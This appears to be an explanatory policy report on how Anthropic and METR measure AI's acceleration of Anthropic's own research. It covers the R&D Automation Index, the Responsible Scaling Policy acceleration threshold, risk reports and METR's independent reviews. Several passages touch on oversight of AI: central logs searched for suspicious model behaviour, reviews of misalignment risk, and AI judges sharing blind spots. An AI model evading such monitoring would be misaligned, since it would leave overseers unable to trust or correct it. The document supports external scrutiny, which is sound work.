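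There is good evidence that checking AI agents' work has become a constraint at Anthropic. Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026), in *How employment is changing at Anthropic*, found that by August interactive AI agents worked six hours for every hour employees worked. Even non-technical employees would have needed half their working week to read everything their agents produced. Employees responded by building tools to keep track of the agents, which the researchers call "meta-work". Output rose as individual employees adopted new AI tools, but the extra agent hours did not mean seven times the useful work, because people could not pay attention to everything the agents did.

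Faster research work is also different from faster progress in what AI can do, which depends on computing power as well as labour. Some tasks also matter far more than others. Claude could lead thousands of routine tasks with little effect on the next model, or contribute to one discovery that makes training much more efficient. *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (ETV Bharat, 2026) quotes Anthropic's co-founder Sam McCandlish, who wrote in November that AI was speeding up the company's research but that it was hard to say exactly how much. Outsiders have less access to the company's data than he does, so they should not expect to work it out from the 26%.

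### Counting AI-written code

Anthropic also reported that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company merged in May. That does not mean the company's engineers were five times as productive, because writing code is only part of their work.

The percentage can rise without saving any human work. For example, an engineer who used to write 1,000 lines of code a week might still write 1,000 while Claude adds 4,000 lines of tests, internal tools and experiments that she would not have had time for. Claude would then have written 80% of the code, but she would be as busy as before. The extra code might be very valuable, or it might mainly give her colleagues more to review. The second is realistic, since human code review had already become the constraint at Anthropic by June, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*.

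The R&D Automation Index is a better measure than the share of code written by AI because it also covers other kinds of research work and distinguishes leading a task from helping with it. If a company's engineers planned their code in detail and used AI only to type it out, AI could write a very high share of the code without leading any of the work.

### How reliable the ratings are

Business Today reports that Anthropic acknowledged the risk of using AI systems to evaluate AI-generated work. Using a separate Claude model as the judge helps if the first one misread a particular record, but two Claude models may share blind spots. The records could also mislead both models. An agent usually leaves a detailed log, while a researcher who works out the plan on a walk may leave only the prompt she types afterwards. A judge that sees only the records could then credit Claude with leading work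 that she had mostly designed.

Small errors at the boundary between AL3 and AL4 would have a large effect on the measured share of AI-led work, because so much of the work is at AL3. Suppose the judge correctly identified all the AI-led work but also wrongly rated one in ten AL3 tasks as AL4. The true share of AI-led work would then be about 19%, not 26%. A judge that was too strict would make the share look too low.

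The rise is probably more trustworthy than the exact level, because a judge that gave the "leads" rating too freely should also have given it to more than 1% of the work in February, unless Claude was collaborating on very little work then. To test the level, Anthropic could have the people who did the work rate a random sample of it without seeing Claude's ratings, then publish how often their ratings matched Claude's.

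Changes in the mix of tasks are harder to handle. Anthropic took its sample from July, but it reports results for February and August. If it applied July's list to February, it would miss work that staff had stopped doing by July and include tasks they took up only because agents had made them easy. If it drew up a new list for each month, the index could rise without AI taking over any existing work. For example, if a lab with 100 units of human-led work added 35 units of AI-led work that nobody would have bothered with before, AI would lead 26% of the total, although people still led everything they had led at the start.

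Statisticians who measure inflation have a similar problem, because a fixed basket of goods goes out of date and a changing one makes prices harder to compare over time. They often publish more than one index. Anthropic could likewise publish one figure for a fixed list of tasks and another for the tasks its staff currently do.

Anthropic has two incentives to report a high figure. It supports the company's argument that governments should pay attention to the pace of AI development, and it helps the company market Claude to businesses as something that can take over their work. These incentives are a reason to want someone outside Anthropic to check the result, though they are not a reason to think that the company adjusted it.

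### Comparing companies

Anthropic wants other AI companies to publish similar measurements regularly, but acknowledges that there is no standard method. Even if companies used the same five levels above zero, their results might not be comparable. A company that split debugging into ten categories and planning into one would get a different result from a company that did the reverse, unless both weighted the categories by something like the time they take. Companies would also need to agree on how many corrections a human can make while the AI still counts as "leading" a task.

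OpenAI's published data do not fill this gap. Its figure of 3.1 agent workdays per human workday covers its research organisation, while Anthropic's six to one, from Wilmers and colleagues, counts interactive agents and includes non-technical staff. The two figures therefore do not show that Anthropic had automated twice as much. In November, Pachocki observed that the most commonly discussed metrics of AI's part in its own development concern how far it augments or replaces researchers. He proposed perplexity, which describes the resulting model rather than AI's share of the work.

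The two approaches could complement each other, because a work share can rise long before anyone sees better models, and perplexity can fall for reasons unrelated to automation. Mowshowitz quotes a METR employee, writing in a personal capacity under the name Tenobrus, who thought gains in computing efficiency made up a very large part of the acceleration in AI research. Neither a work share nor a count of agents would measure such gains directly.

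Anthropic's headline figures leave out two simpler measures that would be among the most useful. Charnock and colleagues had asked for both: how long models run without human steering, and how many training-pipeline changes experts review. These would help with decisions the index is a poor guide to, such as whether a company needs more reviewers to keep up with its agents, or whether a government should require a minimum level of human involvement in AI research. If the share of expert-reviewed changes fell from 90% to 30% while Claude's share of the work rose, that would be a much clearer warning than the rise alone.

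### What follows from a higher score

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy would not require any action if the index reached 50% or even 90%. The policy's threshold for AI research concerns how fast capabilities improve and whether AI plausibly explains any speedup, according to *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026). The index could be useful evidence about the cause of a speedup. If progress sped up while Claude led almost none of the research, AI would be a less likely cause.

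Anthropic also said it would expect its numbers to shift if companies coordinated to slow frontier development, as its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had proposed five days earlier. That would link the measurements more directly to a decision, but companies would first have to agree to slow down. They could then use the share of computing used for safety work, for instance, to check whether a partner had moved resources away from building more capable models. They would need a shared definition of safety work, since each company would have a reason to count as much of its computing as possible.

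The company plans to keep publishing the measurements and to let outside evaluators from several organisations monitor them, with access comparable to that of its own risk assessment teams. Unlike readers of the September post, these evaluators could look at the work records and rate the tasks themselves. This need not take long, because a small sample would be enough to expose a seriously inflated figure. If they rated a random sample of 200 tasks and found Claude leading 26% of them, the margin of error would be about six percentage points either way, which is too wide to settle whether the true share is 24% or 28%.

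How much the public would learn from such a check depends on what the evaluators are allowed to publish. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), a separate study of the speed of progress, states that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR considered most informative. For the index, evaluators could avoid much of this problem by publishing how often their ratings matched Claude's, without describing any of the tasks.

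## Anthropic's acceleration threshold and its risk reports

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy sets a threshold for AI that speeds up AI research. The company can reach it if its AI capabilities start to improve at twice their earlier rate, so a progress measure such as AECI can serve as evidence for a safety decision. Anthropic assessed the risk from automated research in risk reports dated February and August 2026. METR reviewed both reports with access to non-public material. It agreed with Anthropic's overall ratings but disputed important parts of the reasoning.

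### The current threshold

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in force since 8 July, gives two ways to meet the threshold. One is for Anthropic's models to become able to replace all its research scientists and research engineers at a competitive cost, meaning within a factor of five. The other is "dramatic acceleration" in AI progress, which requires all of the following:

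- Anthropic observes or expects "double the rate of progress" in aggregate AI capabilities, compared with the rate it would expect without significant AI contributions to the research.
- The new rate is also double the fastest that Anthropic has observed over at least three model generations without such contributions.
- It is plausible that automated research or engineering accounts for a substantial part of the doubling, as opposed to causes such as more staff or computing power, so that the trend seems likely to lead to even greater acceleration.

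Doubling the rate of progress means making two years' worth of progress in one. In the policy's example, a normal year brings three times as much computing power and a threefold improvement in algorithms, which together are equivalent to nine times the computing power. Two such years would bring an 81-fold increase, which a company progressing at double the rate would achieve in one. Doubling researchers' productivity would not necessarily double the rate of progress.

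The policy gives no dates for the reference period, so someone has to decide when AI's contribution to research became significant. If the period includes months in which AI was already helping a lot, the old rate will look faster and the acceleration smaller.

The July version also settled how to treat cases where progress would have slowed without AI. Suppose capabilities used to rise by 10 points a year on some index. Now that the easy improvements have run out, they would rise by only 7 points a year without AI, but they rise by 15 with it. That is more than double the rate without AI, but only one and a half times the old rate. Anthropic would not count this as crossing the threshold, because the threshold is meant to detect the start of dramatic recursive self-improvement, and a trend like this might continue at the same pace.

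That reasoning is sound, but the revision came a week before 15 July, the date of the models that the August risk report assessed, and it ruled out one way of crossing the threshold. Outsiders cannot tell whether the change affected the result. Anthropic acknowledged that the threshold had "proven difficult to operationalize".

### What crossing the threshold requires

For each threshold, the policy lists what Anthropic plans to do itself and what it recommends for the whole industry. For automated research, Anthropic plans to:

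- complete ambitious research projects on protecting its systems from the best-resourced attackers;
- keep central logs of all critical AI development and use AI to search them for security threats and suspicious behaviour by people or models;
- assess Claude's alignment systematically, including by studying the model's internal workings;
- become better at finding jailbreaks than all the participants in its bug bounty programme combined;
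- report on this work in its risk reports, with review by at least one outside expert.

The industry recommendations are much more demanding. A developer should be able to argue strongly that its models would not significantly help even state-backed attackers who use or steal them to cause a catastrophe. The same should hold for malicious insiders, including the chief executive. The developer should also show that the models are unlikely to cause a catastrophe on their own. Anthropic does not promise to meet these standards unless other companies do too.

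Much of Anthropic's own plan was already under way. In April, the company announced that it had launched the security research projects and set more detailed goals for them. Crossing the threshold therefore makes this work more urgent but does not necessarily add much to it. OpenAI's framework has a more immediate consequence at its Critical level, where OpenAI must halt development until it has specified adequate safeguards.

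The policy is firmer about outside review. Anthropic must arrange a full review of a risk report if it covers a "highly capable" model, meaning one that has crossed the automated research threshold, and if the public version omits too much for readers to judge the conclusions. The reviewer would see everything except what Anthropic had to remove for legal reasons, and could publish any criticism that did not reveal confidential information. But Anthropic decides whether the model has crossed the threshold, and its leadership or governing bodies decide whether the redactions are extensive enough to require a review. As a partial safeguard, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps choose Anthropic's board, can request a review in other cases.

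Anthropic also promises to delay AI development and deployment in some circumstances, which depend on its competitors.

| Situation | What Anthropic promises |
|---|---|
| It has a highly capable model or will imminently develop one, and has clear evidence that no competitor soon will | Delay as needed until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or no longer believes it has a significant lead |
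| It has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, now or soon, can make a strong safety argument | Match or exceed those competitors' overall risk reduction, delaying as needed |
| It has strong evidence that a competitor uses a significantly better safeguard, which Anthropic could adopt at similar or lower cost | Make a significant effort to match it, without necessarily delaying |

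If a careless competitor is close behind, neither promise to delay applies. Anthropic also expects to often lack the information to tell which situation it is in. The policy still allows Anthropic to pause, and the company says it would strongly consider doing so, but if it did not pause, an outsider could not show that it had broken a promise.

Another problem is that the threshold can depend on the company's rate of progress, while the rules apply to individual models. According to Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, Anthropic said in an amendment to its share prospectus, filed on 10 November, that it met the threshold because of its overall progress and the models it expected to build. In the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, dated the day before the filing, Anthropic did not consider that model to have met the threshold, though it was uncertain. Both statements can be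 true, but together they leave it unclear whether Anthropic has a "highly capable" model that would trigger the outside review. Anthropic's promise to delay when it is in the lead fits this situation better because it covers models the company is about to develop.

### How version 3.0 changed the policy

Anthropic first added a threshold for AI research in October 2024. According to *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy*, an entry in ETO AGORA's database of AI policy documents, a model could originally reach the threshold by fully automating the work of an entry-level, remote-only researcher at Anthropic, or by causing a dramatic acceleration in "effective scaling". In March 2025 Anthropic split these criteria into two levels. Once a model crossed the lower level, AI R&D-4, Anthropic had to identify the most immediate risks from models pursuing misaligned goals and explain how it had reduced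 them.

On 10 February 2026 Anthropic determined that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the acceleration threshold, but acknowledged that confidently ruling this out was becoming harder and required more subjective judgement than it would like. It still published a report on the risk of sabotage by the model, as it had promised to do for models clearly more capable than Opus 4.5.

Version 3.0 replaced the old levels two weeks later. It described the new threshold partly as compressing two years of AI progress from the 2018–2024 period into one. Readers pointed out that this could refer to either capabilities or researchers' productivity, and in April version 3.1 specified capabilities. The current test for replacing researchers concerns the entire research staff, a much higher bar than replacing one entry-level employee. The policy suggests that earlier or more easily measured thresholds might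 be sensible, but it does not include one for AI research. Anthropic kept some of the old requirement's substance, because its risk reports must assess the danger from misaligned models whether or not those models can automate research.

The rewrite also changed the pledge to pause. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) described the policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless safeguards kept the risk at an acceptable level. That commitment did not depend on what competitors did.

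Anthropic (2026) gave several reasons for the change when it announced the new version. One was that capability thresholds had turned out to be more ambiguous than it had expected. In biology, for example, its models passed most of the quick tests, so the company could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the results were not good evidence that the risk was high. A long laboratory study had not settled the question, partly because more powerful models are available by the time such studies finish.

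Anthropic had also hoped that reaching a threshold would persuade governments and competitors to act, but this had mostly not happened. Some of the stronger safeguards might be impossible for one company to achieve alone. RAND considered its highest level of security for model weights "currently not possible", and thought companies would probably need help from national security agencies to reach it. Anthropic could have defined its future safeguards weakly enough to meet them easily, but it thought this would undermine the purpose of the policy.

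Anthropic's main argument for making the pledge conditional is that society faces the combined risk from all AI developers. If Anthropic paused and less careful companies did not, those companies would set the pace of AI development, and Anthropic would be less able to do safety research on the most advanced models.

Nathan Calvin, an AI policy advocate, included the rewrite in a list of actions that he thought cast doubt on Anthropic's identity as a safety-focused company. Mowshowitz recounts in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* that Calvin objected to version 3.0 because it had abandoned unilateral commitments to slow down or stop if the company could not provide enough assurance about risk. Dario Amodei replied with his own list, which included delaying Mythos, filtering biological content aggressively and supporting California's AI safety law, SB 53. Mowshowitz agreed that these actions had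 required sacrifices from Anthropic.

Amodei's list is good evidence that Anthropic sometimes makes sacrifices for safety, but it does not address the point about commitments. Anthropic delayed Mythos voluntarily, and a promise is most useful when a company would be tempted to act differently without it. The argument about competitors is stronger, since an unconditional pause could leave the most dangerous work to less careful companies. But it would be easier to accept if the policy reversed the burden of proof and required Anthropic to delay unless it could show that a competitor was close behind.

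### How AECI measures progress

To tell whether progress has doubled, Anthropic needs a measure that does not stop rising when models master a particular test. AECI is its version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which uses a method from educational testing called item response theory. Epoch AI's basic model of a benchmark score is:

expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D)))

C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and a describes how sharply scores rise as capability increases. A computer estimates all these values together by finding the ones that best fit many models' scores on many benchmarks. Two models that share no benchmarks can still be placed on the same scale if a third model shares some with each of them.

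Suppose a benchmark has a difficulty of 140 and a is 0.1. The model's expected score then rises as follows.

| Capability | Expected score |
|---|---|
| 140 | 50% |
| 150 | 73% |
| 160 | 88% |
| 170 | 95% |
| 180 | 98% |

The first ten-point gain in capability adds 23 percentage points to the score, and the last adds only three. Near the top of a benchmark, a few flawed questions could hide a large improvement. The index can keep distinguishing between models only if someone keeps creating harder benchmarks.

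The slope of AECI is the number of points that models gain per year, and the acceleration factor is the recent slope divided by the earlier one. Treating a factor of two as twice the rate of progress assumes that ten points represent the same amount of progress anywhere on the scale. The policy's example uses multiples of effective computing power, so the two measures would match only if each AECI point corresponded to roughly the same percentage increase in effective computing power.

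Outsiders cannot recompute Anthropic's result because they lack its scores for unreleased models. Anthropic's co-founder Sam McCandlish said in a statement reproduced by ETV Bharat that the "sensitive internal data" METR received included these scores. Researchers could build a similar index from public models, but it might give a different answer. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz wrote that someone looking only at released models could argue that Mythos was a single jump in an otherwise steady trend, but that adding the unreleased models made this argument untenable.

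Even a complete index would not show why progress had sped up. Anthropic had to address this in the system card for Mythos Preview, when the slope had risen but the company did not attribute the rise to AI. *Autonomy Threat Models*, a third-party summary of the card, lists its reasons:

- Anthropic interviewed the people involved and traced the gains confidently to particular advances by human researchers.
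- The slope reflects the work that went into building a model, so it cannot show what that model will contribute to the next one.
- Anthropic thought the fourfold gain in staff productivity was well below what it would take to double the pace of progress.
- Early claims that AI had made large research contributions did not hold up when Anthropic investigated them.

The argument about productivity depends on how strongly progress responds to research labour. If the pace of progress grew with the square root of productivity, a fourfold gain in productivity would double it. Anthropic must therefore think the relationship is considerably weaker. It could be right, since researchers still have to wait for computing power, but if this assumption is modestly wrong, the same staff survey would imply a different amount of acceleration.

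Anthropic has a reason to act before the slope has doubled, because a model may help researchers for months before its successor's scores show the effect. The current policy lets the company declare the threshold met based on expected progress, which avoids some of this delay but makes the decision depend more on Anthropic's forecasts.

### The February report and METR's review

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) for February was the first under version 3.0. In the section on automated research, the company concluded that Opus 4.6 and Anthropic's less capable models posed a very low risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research in any field. The evidence included a survey of staff about their use of Opus 4.6.

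On 8 May METR published a review that found the report did not adequately support this conclusion. METR thought the survey provided little evidence about the overall risk, for several reasons:

- **Sample size.** The survey had too few respondents. If 20 employees all said that a model could not do a certain job, for instance, the result would still be compatible with about 14% of all staff disagreeing, at the usual 95% confidence level.
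- **Framing.** METR recommended changing how the survey presented its questions. An employee might give a different impression if asked whether a model could replace a colleague than if asked how long last week's work would have taken without it.
- **Detail.** The answer options were too coarse. A plain "no" could come from someone who thinks a model is years away from an ability and from someone who thinks it is almost there.
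- **Calibration.** Earlier METR research had shown that it is difficult to get accurate estimates from similar surveys. If most people misjudge AI's effect in the same direction, asking more of them will not correct the error.

Anthropic had also counted one missing response to a question as a negative answer. This was a small mistake, but it matters more in a small survey, and someone who read only the summary would have struggled to detect it.

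METR also objected more broadly that Anthropic's argument overlooked the possibility that AI could speed up research substantially before it could automate all of it. This was a serious omission because the policy's threshold covers acceleration as well as full automation.

METR would probably have disagreed with Anthropic's conclusion if it had relied only on the report's evidence. It accepted the conclusion because more evidence had appeared since the release of Opus 4.6, including METR's own evaluations and the lack of any public reports of the model automating research in an important field. The lack of such reports is reasonable evidence here because many people outside Anthropic could use Opus 4.6. It would be much weaker evidence for a model that only Anthropic could use.

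METR published two versions of its review. The original assessed the report as it stood on 27 April, and the *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* took account of corrections that METR expected Anthropic to make. The objections about calibration and partial automation remained in the update. METR recommended reading the original, which makes it easier to see what Anthropic had written before an outsider checked it.

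Neither version covered Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had announced a month before the reviews came out. By the time the public got an independent opinion on Opus 4.6, Anthropic was already using a much more capable model.

### The August report in public and in private

Anthropic's second risk report, published on 14 August, was 186 pages long and covered February to July, according to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). The blog says the risk rating for automated research stayed at "low", but with noticeably less conviction. METR had described the February rating as "very low", so the rating may have risen a step in between.

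The report covered Model 2, which Anthropic had no plans to release externally. The company was less confident in its assessment of this model than it had been in earlier reports because its most concrete task-based evaluations "no longer capture increases in models' capabilities", as quoted in Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). Anthropic therefore has to rely more on surveys, AECI and judgement. The new reporting requirement was useful in this respect, since the public might not have known that Model 2 existed without the risk report.

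*AI hallucinating misleading information*, a LessWrong post about the report, notes that Anthropic's capabilities were growing faster than linearly, but that Anthropic did not think this growth had reached the policy's definition of a doubling. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026) reported that AI had made the company's research significantly faster, though not yet twice as fast.

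The private version was less definite. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, compares the two:

| | Public version | Private version |
|---|---|---|
| Estimate | Significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2" | A central estimate just below 2 |
| Confidence | Stated as not yet having reached 2 | More likely too high than too low, but "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall" |

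METR used figures from the private report to calculate that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied an acceleration of 1.97. According to Brinsa, METR suggested that it would have been more informative to describe the result as roughly two than as less than two.

This seems right, because no available method can measure research acceleration to within 2%, so an estimate of 1.97 can't show which side of the threshold Anthropic was on. If the error in that estimate were normally distributed with a standard deviation of 0.3, for example, there would be about a 46% chance that the true value was above 2. Anthropic's belief that its estimate was probably too high would reduce that chance, but readers would still need to know about it.

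The public wording could still have accurately summarized Anthropic's best guess, but readers would have learned much more from the private version about how close the company was to its threshold. Anthropic's policy allows redactions for legal, commercial, privacy or public safety reasons, and none of these obviously applies to a statement that the company might already have passed a factor of two.

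METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (5 November 2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models of 15 July was low. But METR thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's "early warning threshold". Both can be true because a company can speed up its research well before its models could cause a catastrophe, and an early warning is supposed to come before serious danger.

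METR could check the public claims because it had the private report and extensive other non-public data. Anthropic could redact non-public information from METR's review, but METR could disclose that Anthropic had done so and whether any findings depended significantly on the redacted information. METR said it had described all the redactions important to its conclusions.

A separate review of the same risk report had stricter terms. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, relied only on the internal version of the report. Anthropic had the right to veto publication of the review or redact any part of it, but made no redactions. The reviewers made minor changes after receiving the company's feedback and changed none of their conclusions.

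A right of veto can affect a review even if the company never uses it, because reviewers may soften a criticism to get the rest of their work published. There is no evidence that this happened here. The policy's formal review process would not allow such a veto, because reviewers can publish what they like as long as they protect confidential information. That process also asks reviewers to comment publicly within 30 days of receiving a report. METR's reviews of the August report appeared 67 and 83 days after its publication, by which time Anthropic had released newer models.

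### Later estimates in system cards

Because risk reports appear only every three to six months, system cards can give the public more recent estimates. Anthropic launched Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September, and the model's card put the speed-up at 1.5 times or more, according to Mowshowitz. The card for Claude Haiku 5.5 put it at about 1.7 times. METR's November assessment then estimated that AECI had been rising at 1.9 times its earlier rate.

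These figures do not establish a steady climb from 1.5 to 1.7 to 1.9. "At least 1.5" is a lower limit, so it is compatible with all the later estimates and with the private August figure of just below two. Mowshowitz attributes the change from 1.7 to 1.9 to the inclusion of more unreleased models, which means at least part of the increase came from better data about progress that had already happened.

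The estimates may also measure different things. The public August figure compared the speed of Anthropic's research with its speed without AI assistance, while the slope of AECI compares capabilities with an earlier period. The two could differ if progress would have slowed without AI, the case Anthropic excluded from its threshold in July.

Publishing an estimate with each model is still better than making the public wait for the next risk report. Anthropic could make the estimates comparable by stating the reference period each time, giving an uncertainty range, and reporting the result with and without unreleased models. It could do this without revealing the individual benchmark scores or the research methods behind them.

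## METR's assessment of the pace of progress at Anthropic

On 5 November 2026, the same day as its review of the August risk report, METR published a separate assessment of how fast Anthropic's models were improving. It concluded that Anthropic was probably improving them about twice as fast as it had before October 2025, and that AI probably accounted for most of the speed-up. METR is an outside organisation and had access to extensive internal data, so its assessment is better evidence than the company's own statements. But Anthropic removed much of that data from the published version, and people still disagreed about whether the result meant the company had crossed its own threshold.

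### How METR studied Anthropic

METR worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). It wanted to know whether the company's capabilities were growing faster than before, how much of any acceleration was due to AI, and whether anything was likely to stop progress from speeding up further. Mowshowitz reproduces METR's summary of the evidence it saw, which included:

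- benchmark scores for unreleased models, with sample tasks and the amount agents spent on them;
- past data on the efficiency of Anthropic's algorithms and the strength of its models in pretraining and reinforcement learning;
- the computing power used for training in various areas;
- staff numbers, and records crediting progress to particular people;
- internal surveys on how much AI helped each team, along with data on code output and spending on agents;
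- internal documents about research contributions that AI had made autonomously.

METR also held about 15 interviews with key staff. The topics were broad, but the two organisations had set them in advance and left out particularly sensitive ones. In a few cases, Anthropic withheld relevant information that it considered too sensitive. METR worked most closely with two employees who it believed knew more than anyone else at Anthropic about measuring the acceleration. These employees collected data, did some of the analysis and commented on METR's work. Their help probably prevented many misunderstandings, but it also gave them some influence over how METR interpreted the evidence.

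Anthropic did not pay for the assessment. METR relies on donations and accepts no compensation for its work, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. But AI companies give METR access to their models and tokens, effectively letting it use the models for free, and it needs this access for its research, engineering and evaluations. METR's *Featured Research* page lists Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI among these companies. METR therefore has some reason to stay on good terms with the companies it assesses.

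Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public when the assessment came out. Investors might welcome news of fast progress, but the same news could encourage governments to regulate the company, so it is hard to say which result would have suited Anthropic best. METR's team had not expected substantial acceleration, according to Mowshowitz, and the researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times that year. This makes it less likely that METR's expectations biased its result.

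### The estimates

METR published one estimate based on AECI, Anthropic's benchmark index, and a broader judgement that also took the other evidence into account.

| | Central estimate | Range | Compared with |
|---|---|---|---|
| Growth of AECI since October 2025 | 1.9 times | 1.5 to 2.8 (95% confidence interval) | Growth before October 2025 |
| Overall pace in October 2026 | About 2 times | METR would not be surprised by 1.3 or 3 | March 2024 to October 2025 |
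| Share of the current acceleration due to AI | About 80% | Very uncertain | Not applicable |

At 1.9 times their earlier rate, Anthropic's models would gain nearly as many points on AECI in one year as they used to gain in two. NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* quotes a similar comparison from METR, which found that Anthropic seemed to have made as much benchmark progress in the past year as between October 2023 and October 2025.

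The confidence interval in the table reflects the scatter in the data, but not the possibility that AECI is a poor measure of progress. METR's broader judgement allows for both, so it makes sense that its range is wider at both ends. Mowshowitz calls the range of 1.3 to 3 a confidence interval, but METR worded it more loosely and did not attach a probability to it. METR's researchers disagreed among themselves. Most of those who worked on the project thought the pace had probably doubled, according to *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran*, uncutnews.ch's German translation of METR's text.

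The judgement applies only to well-specified tasks, which software or a language model can grade. Chan and Huamani, in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid CEO's call to slowdown*, report METR's warning that progress on "messy" tasks might not have accelerated as much. For example, a model could get much better at making a program pass a set of tests without getting much better at deciding which program to write. This limitation is significant because a lot of research is work of the second kind.

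The estimate could also be too high if Anthropic's progress between 2023 and 2025 was unusually slow. For example, if a normal rate was 12 points a year rather than 10, a rate of 19 would be only about 1.6 times as fast. Chan and Huamani describe this as the possibility that Anthropic had understated its earlier progress, but METR's concern was that progress may have been slow, not that Anthropic had reported it inaccurately.

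METR also gave reasons its estimate might be too low. Some growth rates had risen further in recent months, and an average since October 2025 would understate the current pace if progress were still accelerating at the end of the period. AECI had also sometimes grown more slowly than AI's real-world effects.

### What the unreleased models add

The assessment included three recent models that Anthropic had not released, which METR knew as Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4. Their training finished in July, August to September, and September to October respectively, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* METR also included an unreleased model from 2022.

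METR's figure was higher than the 1.7 in the system card for Claude Haiku 5.5 because of the newest of these models. Without unreleased models, Claude Mythos Preview could look like a single jump in an otherwise steady trend. The example below uses invented numbers to show why a few more models can make such a difference. In it, the old rate is 10 points a year, and gains are counted from October 2025.

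| | April 2026 | October 2026 | October 2027, if the pattern continues |
|---|---|---|---|
| One jump of 9 points in April, otherwise the old rate | 14 | 19 | 29 |
| A steady rate of 19 points a year | 9.5 | 19 | 38 |

Both patterns produce the same gain in the first year but lead to very different forecasts for the second. The best way to tell them apart is to look at what happened after the jump. Between April and October, models would gain 5 points under the first pattern and 9.5 under the second. Models 2, 3 and 4 are especially useful evidence because they all finished training in the second half of this period, but outsiders could not test any of them.

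The comparison is fair only if the same event, such as release, is used to date every model. If an analyst dated older models by their release and newer ones by the end of their training, the newer models would seem to have arrived early and the recent trend would look too steep. Reproducing METR's estimate therefore requires knowing which dates it used, as well as the scores.

Public data had already shown a different acceleration. In April, Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) fitted several trends to four measures of AI capability and tested how well each predicted data left out of the fit. Three of the four measures showed strong evidence of acceleration, which Epoch AI attributed to reasoning models. Those models had begun to appear by September 2024, so METR's reference period already includes some of their effect. A reader of these results in April could reasonably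 have concluded that AI progress had sped up, but would have had little reason to think that AI was speeding up its own development.

### How much of the acceleration is due to AI

METR's case that AI was the main cause of the faster progress rests partly on ruling out the most obvious alternative, faster growth in the computing power used for training. Models usually improve when companies train them with more computing power. METR had data on this computing power and was confident that, even if training runs were still getting larger, they were not growing fast enough to explain the change.

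Other possible causes of the acceleration are that Anthropic hired more researchers, made some unusually valuable discoveries or gave its staff more computing power for experiments. METR's access to staff numbers and to records of who had made which advances would have helped it assess the first two. METR thought that causes other than AI had probably played a large role in late 2025. AI's contribution then grew, and by October 2026 METR put it at roughly 80% of the acceleration.

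The 80% figure is AI's share of the increase in the pace of progress. It does not mean that AI did 80% of Anthropic's research, or that progress would have fallen by 80% without it. If the pace doubled from 10 points a year to 20, AI would account for 8 of the extra 10 points and other causes for 2. Without AI, Anthropic's models would still have gained 12 points a year.

Staff told METR that AI sped up research mainly by helping people, and less by contributing on its own. This fits Anthropic's September estimate that Claude led about a quarter of the measured work and collaborated on most of the rest. But the public cannot follow METR's reasoning from this evidence to a figure of 80%, which METR considered very uncertain. METR's weaker conclusion, that AI probably caused most of the acceleration, is easier to accept.

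### Why twelvefold productivity is weak evidence

Anthropic's employees reported much larger gains. In informal Slack polls, those using the company's most capable internal model estimated on average that AI made them about 12 times as productive. That was double what staff had reported a few months earlier, when they were using Claude Mythos 5.

METR treated these answers as very weak evidence because people had put little effort into them and because one employee's gain is not the same as a gain for the whole company. The answers also came from users of the most capable model, who may have had more suitable work for it than their colleagues.

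It isn't clear what "12 times as productive" means either. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* discussed this problem in April, when Anthropic reported a fourfold gain. On one straightforward interpretation, a fourfold gain means that Anthropic's AI is as valuable to the company as having employees who, without AI, did four hours' work in every hour, including meetings and thinking as well as coding. Redwood Research thought it very unlikely that the AI was worth that much. By the same standard, a twelvefold gain would be equivalent to each employee doing 12 hours' work in one, so people who gave that answer probably meant something narrower, such as how much faster they finished the tasks they now gave to Claude.

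In May, METR (2026) had published a survey of 349 technical workers about AI's effect on their work, and the results support this explanation. The median respondent reported working three times as fast, but the median estimates of the increase in the work's value were only 1.4 to 2 times. METR had expected this gap, since people can use AI to finish many extra low-value tasks. It suspected that even the lower estimates might be too high.

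The twelvefold figure is difficult to reconcile with METR's estimate of overall progress. If progress grew with the square root of productivity, a twelvefold gain would make progress about 3.5 times as fast, which is above METR's range. Either staff overestimated their gains or productivity affects progress less than this example assumes, and a Slack poll cannot show which.

Code output gives a less subjective measure. Anthropic had reported that its contributors merged eight times as much code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021 to 2024. Kwa (2026), writing for METR in July, estimated the effect on researchers using several economic models, all of which implied that coding agents alone had more than doubled a researcher's effective output. However, he assumed that a line of code was as useful as before and that programs had not become wordier. If agents used twice as many lines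 for the same job, the eightfold increase in code would be only a fourfold increase in work done. Others at METR disagreed with Kwa, and his calculations had been checked by Claude but not by another person.

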